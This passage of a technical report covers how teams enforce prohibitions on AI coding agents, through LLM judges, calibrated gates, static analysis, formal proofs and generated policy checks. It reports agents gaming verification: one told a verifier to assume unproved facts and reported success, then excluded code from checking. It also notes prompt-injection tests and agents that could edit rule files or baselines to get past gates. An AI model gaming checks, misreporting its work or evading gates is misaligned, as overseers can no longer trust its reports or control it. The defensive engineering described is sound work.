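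Giving the judge more information can move the frontier. Under R5, two edits may be identical even though only one serves the forbidden purpose. A judge given only the edit has to treat them alike, but one that is also given the task may be able to tell them apart. Ray tested this effect on 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. Judging by the action alone would rank the unauthorised action higher half the time. Given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the pairs correctly 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion scored 50%.

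The theorem guarantees only that more information can't make the best possible rule worse; it can still make an actual judge worse. The model that reviews actions in Anthropic's auto mode did worse on a test of dangerous actions when it was also given the agent's own messages and the tools' results. Removing the user's messages instead gave the lowest miss rate, but the model then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the command as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to run a command that overwrites shared history.

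A judge's error rates also depend on the actions it reviews. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls and 46% in a set of instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. It blocked about 10% of permitted items in both sets. A team that uses a judge for R4 or R5 therefore needs to test it on its own rules and code.

### Calibrating a threshold

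A team may want to choose the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a limit. Ray proves that a method called conformal calibration can do this:

1. Collect n actions that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of missing a violation in a session of H actions.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ/H and round it down.
4. Block every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is 0, block everything.

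With 99 known violations, single-action sessions and a 10% limit, k is 10. The threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so at most nine known violations fall below it. The chance of missing a new violation is at most 10%, averaged over the sets of examples the team might have collected.

The guarantee holds only if the known violations and future ones are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Replacing the agent's model could invalidate this assumption, because a new model may break the rule in different ways.

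Calibrating for long sessions takes many examples. To keep the chance of a miss below 5% over 50 actions, the limit for each action is 0.1%, and k is 0 unless the team has at least 999 known violations. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions contained 52 examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the limit by 50 and could work with as few as 19 sessions, but those sessions must be representative as a whole.

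The method doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies the guarantee. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 permitted and 35 forbidden instructions from AgentDojo, using half of the data for calibration. With a 5% limit on missed violations, all 23 gates blocked everything, because about 17 known violations are too few to calibrate a limit that strict. With a 10% limit, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. More examples would help gates meet the 5% limit without blocking everything, but reducing false blocks at 10% also requires a better judge or more information.

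### What the agent does after a block

All of these calculations assume that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next, but a blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray proves that error rates and recordings made without a gate aren't enough to determine the best trade-off once the gate is running. The proof compares two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks their first action. One then stops, while the other may propose a new violation. Recordings made without the gate look the same for both, but the second agent needs further checks after the block.

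Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo tasks containing planted text meant to make it do something harmful. In 389 tasks run with and without a gate, a strict gate prevented harm in 34 tasks, but five others went wrong only when the gate was on. A more lenient gate that used a larger model prevented harm in 29 tasks, while 22 went wrong only with the gate. Ray attributes the new failures to blocks that changed what the agent did next, though some may be due to chance, because the agent's model did not always give the same output. In a larger set of 949 runs, the strict gate blocked 78% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%.

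A gate can partly allow for this by keeping a record of what it has blocked. In a small mathematical example of Ray's, an agent whose action is blocked tries once more. The second attempt always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high score and 2% if it had a low one. With a 5% limit on the risk of a violation, the best gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per session, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number.

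## Bans on what code contains and on what it does

Coding agents also write code that runs long after the session ends, and a prohibition can apply to that code's text or to its behaviour. In JavaScript, for example, `eval` runs a string as code, so a program that passes user input to `eval` lets users run almost anything. A team could ban every call to `eval` in the source or require that the program never run user input as code.

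Code can break a ban on the text `eval` without breaking a ban on running user input as code, and vice versa. `eval("1 + 1")` breaks the textual ban but is harmless. `new Function(userInput)()` doesn't mention `eval`, but it runs the user's input as code. A checker can always decide whether a file breaks the textual ban, but no checker can decide for every program whether it breaks the behavioural one.

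### Checks on text and structure

The simplest check is a string search for `eval(`. It matches comments and longer names that happen to end in the same letters, and it misses `eval (x)` because of the space. A better check parses the file into a syntax tree, in which every call, name and string is a separate node. ContextCov, which Sharma built to turn instruction files into checks, does this with a parser called Tree-sitter. A Tree-sitter query for calls to `eval` in JavaScript is short:

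```
(call_expression
  function: (identifier) @name
  (#eq? @name "eval"))
```

The query finds every function call made by plain name and keeps those where the name is `eval`. The table compares the query with the string search.

| Code | Search for `eval(` | Syntax-tree query | Evaluates user input |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eval(userInput)` | match | match | yes |
| `eval("1 + 1")` | match | match | no |
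| `// never use eval(x)` | match | no match | no |
| `retrieval(userInput)` | match | no match | no |
| `window.eval(userInput)` | match | no match | yes |
| `new Function(userInput)()` | no match | no match | yes |

The query misses `window.eval` because that form refers to the function as a property of `window`, not by its plain name. A developer can add queries for that form and for `Function`, but code can also build the name as it runs, as in `window["ev" + "al"]`.

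Checking rules about architecture requires an import graph, in which each module is a node and each import is an arrow from the importing module to the imported one. ContextCov builds the graph from import statements, which it reads with Python's own parser for Python, Tree-sitter for JavaScript and TypeScript, and text patterns for Go. All of these checks always finish, because a repository contains a finite amount of text.

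### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and deciding it means giving the right yes or no for every program in a finite time. The theorem is about the outputs a program produces for its inputs, so it doesn't apply to textual properties such as containing the word `eval`. It doesn't cover the actions a program takes during a run either, but the same kind of proof works for them.

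The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when given x. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for "the program never evaluates user input". It could solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q:

```
function Q(userInput) {
  simulate(P, x);
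  eval(userInput);
}
```

3. Here `simulate` works through P's steps without letting P affect anything outside the simulation, and it returns when P stops. If P stops, Q goes on to evaluate the user's input. If P runs forever, Q never reaches that line.
4. Give Q to the checker, without running it. The checker reports a violation exactly when P stops on x.

Turing proved that no program can do this for every P and x, so the perfect checker can't exist. Any real checker must give a wrong answer, run forever or answer "don't know" for some programs. The same limit applies to a language model that reviews code, because the model is also a program.

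The theorem doesn't prevent a checker from deciding whether particular programs are safe. For example, a program that has no way to run a string as code never evaluates user input. A checker can even be right every time it calls a program safe, as long as it's allowed to reject some safe programs.

A tool that runs the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find a violation if one is possible, because every violation of a safety property shows up in some finite trace. If none is possible, the search never ends, so it can't confirm that the program satisfies the property. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state, but even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

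If the checker can't determine whether a coding agent's code is safe, the team's gate can refuse it, and the agent can write something simpler.

### Rejecting some harmless programs

Sound static analysis examines code without running it and accepts a program only if no possible run breaks the rule. To do this, it considers a set of behaviours that includes everything the program could do and usually some things it couldn't. This is called over-approximation. Take the following code:

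```
let text = "1 + 1";
if (debugMode) {
  text = userInput;
}
eval(text);
```

The analysis labels each variable "clean" or "possibly user input". `text` starts clean, but the assignment inside the `if` changes its label. The analysis can't determine whether that branch will run, so it keeps the "possibly user input" label afterwards and rejects the call to `eval`. If `debugMode` is always false, this is a false block. For a loop, the analysis repeats until no label changes. Labels only change from clean to possibly user input, so a program with n variables allows at most n changes, and the analysis always finishes.

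The same method works for R4, the ban on credentials in logs. If the developer marks headers as possible credentials and the log as a forbidden destination, the analysis can reject the earlier example, a line that logs every incoming request with its headers, before any user has signed in. The developer must also list the functions that make data safe, such as one that removes access tokens, or the analysis will reject harmless log messages too. If a listed function has a bug, the analysis will miss the resulting leak.

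An analysis is sound only for the language features it accounts for. One that ignores names built at runtime misses the `eval` call in `window["ev" + "al"](userInput)`.

### Restricting the language

Another approach is to ban the features that make behaviour hard to predict. Rust's compiler tracks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory, and rejects code that might read memory after the program has freed it. Code in a block marked `unsafe` can bypass some of this protection. The setting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject every such block in a package, and nothing later in the package's code can turn it off. Together with the compiler's normal checks, the ban on a keyword then guarantees something about the code's behaviour. The setting doesn't cover the libraries the package uses, which may contain their own `unsafe` blocks.

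The guarantee also depends on the compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, the model found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program with no `unsafe` code that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026), which presents the same research, also reports over 100 flaws in the Linux component that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Such bugs are a much smaller risk than letting an agent write `unsafe` code freely, since an agent is unlikely to hit one by accident.

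Types can restrict code in a similar way. For R4, a team could store credentials in a special type, `Secret`, and write a logging function that accepts only ordinary strings. The compiler would then reject any attempt to log a `Secret`. Some code must still convert the secret to a string, for instance to send it to a server, but a syntax-tree query can list those conversions for a person to review. In TypeScript, the type `any` turns off these checks, so the team would have to ban it too. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) showed with small open models that restrictions can also apply while a model is generating code.

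### Checking the program while it runs

A run-time check has to cover only the current run, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. For example, a website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists what its pages may do. If the policy restricts scripts, the browser refuses to run strings as code unless the policy explicitly allows it. The browser checks the operation itself, so it blocks `eval`, `window.eval` and `new Function` alike. It also blocks harmless uses such as `eval("1 + 1")`.

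The disadvantage is that the browser blocks the call only when a user reaches that part of the program, which may be months after the agent wrote it. The user is safe, but the feature doesn't work, and the agent is no longer there to fix it.

### Proofs and inductive invariants

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it follows a rule. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking it is mechanical, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. This suits coding agents because an agent needs a proof only for its own program, and if it can't find one, it can change the program.

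Dafny, Verus and Lean are three of the languages that people use for such proofs. The following Dafny program adds up the numbers in a list, and Dafny checks that it never reads outside the list:

```
method Total(a: array<int>) returns (s: int)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i
  {
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The line beginning with `invariant` states a condition that must hold before every pass through the loop. Dafny checks this without running the loop, by confirming that the condition holds at the start, where `i` is 0, and that if it holds before a pass, it also holds after. The second check succeeds because adding 1 to a number that isn't negative can't make it negative. A condition that passes both checks is an inductive invariant. Together with the loop's own test, `i < a.Length`, this one shows that every read is within the list,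 however long the list is.

A condition can be true throughout every run without being inductive. In this program i is never −1, but "i is not −1" fails the second test. If i were −2, the condition would hold before the pass and fail after it. The program never reaches −2, but the condition alone doesn't rule that out. The proof therefore needs the stronger condition that i is at least 0. Proving that something never happens often requires finding a stronger condition like this.

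### What AI agents can now prove

Agents can now find proofs for many single functions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark in which the tested models together solved 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) contains about 1,000 Rust programming problems with formal specifications, which state what each program must do. Given the specification and the code, GPT-5.5 produced a valid Verus proof for 13.82% of the problems on its first attempt.

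By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for every problem in the benchmark. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could test their proofs in Lean without limit and submit each one up to 40 times, so the Lean and Verus results aren't directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The model may have seen some of the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

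Whole repositories were harder for slightly older models. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write both code and proofs for 43 Lean repositories. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 repositories. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on a few shared invariants it hadn't found. *Specula* (2026) notes that real code rarely states its invariants, so an agent usually has to work them out.

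The result closest to a prohibition comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program checks them, so people don't have to read them all, but someone still has to read the property being proved. A ban on crashing is convenient here because it makes sense for almost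 any library.

### Correct proofs of the wrong requirement

A proof covers only what its specification states. The Dafny program above has a proof that it stays within the list, but its specification doesn't require the result to be the total. If an agent replaced `s := s + a[i]` with `s := a[i]`, the method would return the last number, and Dafny would still accept it.

This happens in realistic software too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, nearly all of it written by AI agents, in which a verifier confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. In a program that implemented SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the connection appeared to start normally. The error became apparent only when the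 program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

A specification can also be too weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it. They also reproduced a published method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on the result. The method's example prompt also lacked such a condition, so the figures show that a program can be verified without any check on its result, but they don't show that the model was unable to write one.

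Their own system required every proof to refer to a definition in the specification. Even so, 11.48% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could account for some failures.

Developers can find a weak specification by giving it wrong answers and seeing whether it rejects them. Xie and colleagues did this with their benchmark after human reviewers had checked it, and found 60 incomplete specifications. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is missing. The specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Developers can test a prohibition the same way, by writing a few examples that break it and making sure the check catches them.

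People leave some requirements out of specifications because they don't think of them as part of correctness. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) ran 127 verified solutions to easy and medium programming problems on the original tests. Only 38 passed. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory, partly because the specifications did not limit time or memory use.

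Agents may also weaken the check. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't complete some proofs told the verifier to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After the instructions banned this, the agent excluded code from verification instead. Breen and colleagues guard against such shortcuts by searching for `assume` and similar constructs and checking that the original requirements are still in the file. The guarantee about how the code behaves therefore depends partly on banning certain text from it.

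The proof checker has to be right as well. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. But mistakes in specifications are probably a bigger problem now that proofs are easy to produce. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and assumptions.

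### R3 as an invariant

If R3 covers only direct imports, the invariant is that no file in the UI layer imports a module in the database layer. A gate can scan the whole repository once and then check one edit at a time. An edit normally changes only the imports of the edited file, so if the invariant held before, only that file can break it. The gate parses the new version of the file and rejects the edit if the file is in the UI layer and imports a database module.

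Configuration files are an exception. TypeScript projects can define short names for modules, such as `@store` for `shared/store.ts`. If an agent redefines `@store` as `db/store.ts`, every UI file that imports `@store` now imports from the database layer, even though no UI file has changed. The gate therefore has to rescan the whole UI layer whenever this configuration is edited.

If R3 also covers indirect imports, checking the edited file isn't enough. Suppose an agent adds these imports one after another:

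| New import | Direct rule | Indirect rule |
|---|---|---|
| `ui/profile.ts` imports `shared/format.ts` | allowed | allowed |
| `shared/settings.ts` imports `db/client.ts` | allowed | allowed |
| `shared/format.ts` imports `shared/settings.ts` | allowed | violation |

The last import only connects two shared files, but it completes a path from `profile.ts` through `format.ts` and `settings.ts` to the database. The gate needs the whole import graph to detect this. When module `a` starts to import module `b`, the new import completes a forbidden path if `a` is reachable from a UI module and a database module is reachable from `b`. Every module counts as reachable from itself. The gate can test the condition by searching backwards from `a` and forwards from `b`, which takes time proportional to the number of modules and imports.

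A stronger invariant lets the gate check single files again. The team chooses a set of modules that must stay free of the database. The set includes the whole UI layer and, for example, everything in `shared`, but no database modules. Modules in the set may import only other modules in the set, so a chain of imports that starts in the UI layer can never reach the database. When a file in the set is edited, the gate only has to check that the file imports nothing from outside the set. The gate will block some edits that don't connect the UI to the database. For example, it would block the second import in the table even if no UI file ever used `settings.ts`.

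In many programs, the UI is supposed to reach the database indirectly, by calling a service layer that queries it. A ban on all indirect imports would forbid this design. The team probably wants every path from the UI to the database to go through the service layer. To check this, the gate can remove the service modules from the graph and look for a path from the UI to the database among the remaining modules.

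These checks cover only the import statements that the parser can resolve. JavaScript can also load a module whose name is computed at run time, and the graph has no arrow for such an import. Banning computed module names closes this gap. A UI file could still send a query to the database over the network without importing anything. "The UI never queries the database" is a ban on behaviour, and an import graph can't show that the code obeys it.

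### Repositories that already break the rule

An invariant has to hold at the start, but existing repositories often contain violations. When Sharma ran 788 generated checks on 12 established Python projects, they reported 5,435 potential violations. Human reviewers judged about 83% of a random sample of 384 to be real, which suggests roughly 4,500 real violations in total. If a gate blocked every other edit until the repository was clean, the agent could only repair old code.

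A practical alternative is the weaker invariant "no new violations". The team records the existing violations as a baseline set, V₀, and requires that the current set, V, contain nothing outside V₀. The invariant holds at the start because the two sets are equal, and the gate preserves it by rejecting any edit that adds a violation outside V₀. When someone fixes an old violation, the gate can also remove it from V₀ so that it can't come back.

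If the check compares only the number of violations, an agent can remove one forbidden import and add another elsewhere without failing it. The baseline therefore has to identify each violation. Line numbers are poor identifiers because adding a line at the top of a file changes all of them. For R3, the importing file together with the imported module works better, although renaming a file makes its old violations look new.

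ContextCov can run its code checks on the whole repository, on the changes in a commit or only on the latest uncommitted edits. Checking only the changes is usually enough to catch forbidden direct imports. For indirect imports, the gate needs the import graphs from before and after the edit, and the team has to decide what counts as a new violation. If the baseline lists pairs of UI and database modules connected by a path, an agent can add a second path between a listed pair without adding to the list. Removing the original path later wouldn't separate the two modules, so the old violation becomes harder to fix. A stricter baseline would list each import that lies on a forbidden path, and the gate would reject any edit that adds to the list.

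The agent must not be able to edit the baseline file, or it could permit new violations by adding them there. A deny rule on the edit tool doesn't cover shell commands, so it is safer to keep the baseline where the agent can't write to it.

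## Translating written prohibitions into checks

Every check described so far starts from an existing formula, query or list, but most developers have only a sentence in an instruction file. A person or a language model can turn that sentence into a check, but a small misreading can produce one that runs without errors and enforces a different rule.

### From a sentence to a gate

In the Visual Studio Code instruction file, R2 reads "NEVER run tests if there are compilation errors". Turning this into a gate takes seven steps, and it is easy to go wrong at each one:

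1. Find the rule. The line above R2 tells agents to check the compile task's output before running any script. A translator that merges the two lines would block every script while the code has errors, even one that helps to fix them.
2. Fix its scope. R2 stands under the heading "Validating TypeScript changes". Without the heading, a TypeScript error would also block the tests of a Python tool in the same repository.
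3. Name the events. R2 needs `edit`, `test`, `build_ok` and `build_fail`. A translator could instead define one event, "the agent runs tests while there are errors", and forbid it. The formula is then trivial, but the predicate has to remember all the earlier calls.
4. Choose the temporal pattern. The literal translation, "always, if the build fails, no tests run", blocks almost nothing, for reasons explained below.
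5. Bind each predicate to something the harness records. In watch mode, TypeScript's compiler reports a clean build as "Found 0 errors". If `build_ok` is a search for "0 errors", it also matches "Found 10 errors", and the gate treats a badly broken build as clean.
6. Test the check on sessions with known answers. If the only failing build in the tests has two errors, the mistake with "0 errors" goes unnoticed.
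7. Have a person review the result. A reviewer who compares only the wording may approve the literal translation, because it sounds just like the original.

The fourth step has the most tempting alternatives. The table applies four formulas to three short sessions. In session A, the agent reads compiler output with errors and runs the tests. In session B, it reads output with errors, edits a file, reads clean output and runs the tests. In session C, it reads clean output, edits a file and runs the tests without checking again.

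| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(build_fail → ¬test) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| G(build_fail → G ¬test) | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| G(build_fail → (¬test W build_ok)) | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| G(test → (¬(edit ∨ build_fail) S build_ok)) | blocked | allowed | blocked |

The first formula is a literal translation of the English sentence. `build_fail` is true only at the call that reads the errors, so the formula forbids only a single call that both reads the errors and runs the tests. The second forbids running tests for the rest of the session after one error. The third and fourth are both reasonable, but they give different results for session C, and the English sentence doesn't specify which result is correct.

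### ContextCov

ContextCov, which Sharma published in March 2026, automates most of these steps. It first parses the instruction file into a tree of headings and text, so that each rule keeps the headings above it. In Sharma's example, the line "Use pytest" is in the "Testing" section under "Backend". A language model combines the line with its headings and writes a rule about backend testing that covers "all unit and integration tests". The headings correctly keep the rule from applying to frontend code, but the model added the part about unit and integration tests, which the developer may not have meant.

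The model then sorts each rule into one of four groups:

| Group | What the rule restricts | Form of the check | Checks generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | commands | code that inspects a command before it runs | 296 |
| Source | the text of the code | a query on the syntax tree | 241 |
| Architecture, decidable from structure | imports and file locations | code that searches the import graph | 158 |
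| Architecture, dependent on meaning | design principles such as R5 | guidance for a model that reviews the change | 93 |

Claude Code writes the checks, tries them out and revises any that seem to flag harmless code. It doesn't look for violations that the checks miss, so the revisions may make some checks too lenient.

To intercept commands, ContextCov places a wrapper program where the shell will find it before the real `npm`. The wrapper runs the check and starts `npm` only if it passes. In Sharma's example, the check receives the command, its arguments and the environment variables. That is enough for R1, but a check for R2 would need more information, for instance from a log that the compile task writes.

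ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks the package managers `npm`, `yarn` and `bun` throughout the repository, even if the developer meant only one directory. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false block by making the instruction more precise, whereas nobody notices a missed violation. Sharma also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person should approve any such change, or the agent could remove any rule that blocks it.

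Sharma tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from 12 Python projects. A language model generated the instruction files from the projects' contributor guides, linter settings and automated workflows. Rules from these sources are probably easier to check than rules developers write by hand.

Human reviewers confirmed 82.81% of the sampled violations. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. It also doesn't measure the share of checks that are correct, because a check that flags hundreds of lines affects the sample far more than one that flags two, and a check that flags nothing doesn't affect it at all.

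In the main experiment, an agent running GPT-5.2 worked on every task under three conditions. In two of them, it could get up to five rounds of feedback, from ContextCov in one and from Claude Opus 4.5 acting as a critic in the other.

| Condition | Final patches without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the prompt | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
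| Instruction file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

ContextCov's own checks determined which patches had violations, and only the agent in the ContextCov condition saw their results while working. The 88.3% figure therefore shows that an agent can act on precise error messages, but is weaker evidence that it followed the instruction file. When the critic judged the finished patches instead, it found nothing wrong with almost the same share in both conditions (30.1% with ContextCov and 29.2% with the prompt only).

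The comparison with the critic condition is the least reliable. Sharma reports 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations for that condition under both scoring methods. Methods this different are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

The benchmark's own tests determine whether a task is solved, so the last column doesn't have this problem. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the prompt alone, and failed nine that it had solved. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.031). The extra feedback rounds may have helped, although the critic's feedback did not. Strict checks could also make tasks harder to solve. On pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the agent solved three of six tasks with the prompt alone and none with ContextCov, but six tasks are too few to establish a cause.

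### Hard-coded examples and vacuous passes

Voria and colleagues generated checks from instruction files that real projects used. Most of the candidate instructions never became a check:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates found in 621 file versions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leaves evidence in a commit | 6,552 |
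| Has an accepted script | 4,123 |

Even the figure of 6,552 is probably too high. A person checked a sample and found that the model had often misclassified instructions as ones that would leave evidence.

For each remaining instruction, a small code model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair was meant to follow the instruction and the other to break it. The pipeline ran every script on every pair. It accepted a script that judged at least two pairs correctly if another script agreed with it on enough of them. This is a low bar, since an accepted script could have misjudged eight of the ten pairs. Voria and colleagues first required scripts to agree exactly, but in a pilot that left almost no instruction with an accepted script.

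Of the observable instructions, 62.9% got a script. The rate was 75.6% for configuration instructions and 72.5% for architecture, but only 48.5% for security, the category that would include R4.

Even among accepted scripts, only 71.3% passed the hand check, and the most common fault was a hard-coded example. Suppose an instruction reads "Name each test file after its module, for example `auth.test.ts`". A faulty script might require a file with exactly that name, so a commit that correctly adds `user.test.ts` fails. Checking whether scripts agree may not reveal the fault, because several can copy the same example.

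A check passes vacuously when it reports success because it found nothing to examine. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% reported compliance for a commit that touched no relevant files. For a prohibition, this result is technically correct, because a commit that changes only documentation can't add a forbidden import. But a script that never recognises imports would also report compliance.

Logical formulas behave the same way, since "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Every session without a test run therefore satisfies R2's formula. If a project switches from `npm test` to `yarn test` and the pattern for `test` matches only the old command, the gate will never block anything again and will report no violations. To detect this, the harness can count how often each predicate is true. If the count for `test` is still zero after 500 sessions of ordinary development, the pattern is probably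 written for the wrong command.

Voria and colleagues reduced the problem by running each script only on commits that touched the kinds of file in its test pairs. About half of the accepted scripts never ran because no commit touched those kinds of file. A larger model would probably write better scripts than the models they used, which ran on local hardware. They still advise having a person review generated scripts before using them for enforcement.

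### Generating policies in Cedar

A restricted policy language lets ordinary software catch some of these mistakes. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services whose rules permit or forbid single requests. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A program derives a schema from the agent's tool definitions. The schema lists the actions and the data that rules can refer to.
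2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and writes Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own tools check the syntax, look for references that don't fit the schema, and flag rules that conflict or have no effect.
4. A second model compares the rules with the original text.
5. Any criticism goes back to the first model, which tries again.

The third step is dependable but limited. It can find a rule that no request could trigger, but it can't find one that looks for `yarn test` in a project that uses `npm`.

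Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy for an earlier study and coded only 23 of its rules by hand. The new coded rules covered more of the policy, though Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy some restrictions from Hong and colleagues' tool code because the written policy didn't contain them.

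Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded sessions through the rules. The agent tried to write to a record in 259 of the sessions with ordinary tasks, and Cedar blocked it in 253. Many of these blocks may be correct, because the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before every write, and the benchmark's designers had no reason to include such an exchange in their tasks. However, a gate that refused every write would have had an even higher block rate. They didn't measure false blocks, so the result shows that the rules have broad coverage, but not that they translate the policy accurately.

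Binding predicates to data can cause false blocks. For example, the policy allows access to records only for patient care, and Hong and colleagues' code accepted that phrase in upper or lower case. The Cedar rule accepts only the lowercase version, so it would block a request whose stated purpose is "Patient care".

Cedar evaluates each request separately and doesn't remember earlier ones. For rules about order, other code has to watch the session and set flags for Cedar to read. A version of R2 could look like this:

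```
forbid(principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "run_tests" &&
  context.session.clean == false
};
```

This rule is easy to read and review, but the difficult part of R2 is now in the code that sets `clean`. Cedar's tools don't examine that code, so it needs its own tests.

### Accuracy of translation into LTL

Another option is to have a model write the temporal formula and let software build the monitor. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) splits this work into stages. A model first replaces the events in a sentence with placeholders, then translates the sentence into LTL with past operators, and then writes the monitor's code. GPT-3.5 got 10% of 30 test sentences right when given only a description of the operators, and 30% after training on 570 examples. Cohen and Peled explain that past operators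 such as S ("since"), which R2 needs, were rarer in the models' training data than the usual future ones.

Newer models do much better. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,475 randomly generated formulas, each described in four English versions. A program checked whether each translation was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, but the length of the English sentence made little difference.

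Most prohibitions are simpler than these random formulas, some of which nest nine temporal operators, but Opus 4.7 scored only 76% on 42 less complex formulas from an earlier benchmark. Faulty paraphrases also caused errors. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that every model had translated wrongly and eventually rewrote 29.3% of the full set, which raised average scores by about ten points.

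In these tests, the sentences already contained the names of the propositions, such as `prop_1`. When the models had to work from instructions to a robot about coloured regions, Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped to 48%. R2 is more like the robot task because its English sentence never mentions `build_ok`.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tests six models on 15 requirements from real software projects. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas) and defining a proposition badly (29), often by combining several conditions in one proposition.

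The hardest requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula stated that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. This leaves out the prohibition because the formula is still true when the system permits an override under one of the conditions. R2 could lose its prohibition in the same way if a developer wrote it as "you may run tests unless there are compilation errors" and it was translated as "if the build is clean, tests are allowed". In a prohibition, the restricted action usually belongs before the arrow, as in G(test → …), so that the formula limits when the action can happen.

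Even a model that makes no logical mistakes can't find information that the sentence doesn't contain, such as what the developer wants in session C.

### Comparing the safeguards

Developers can check a translation in several ways, each of which misses some kinds of mistake:

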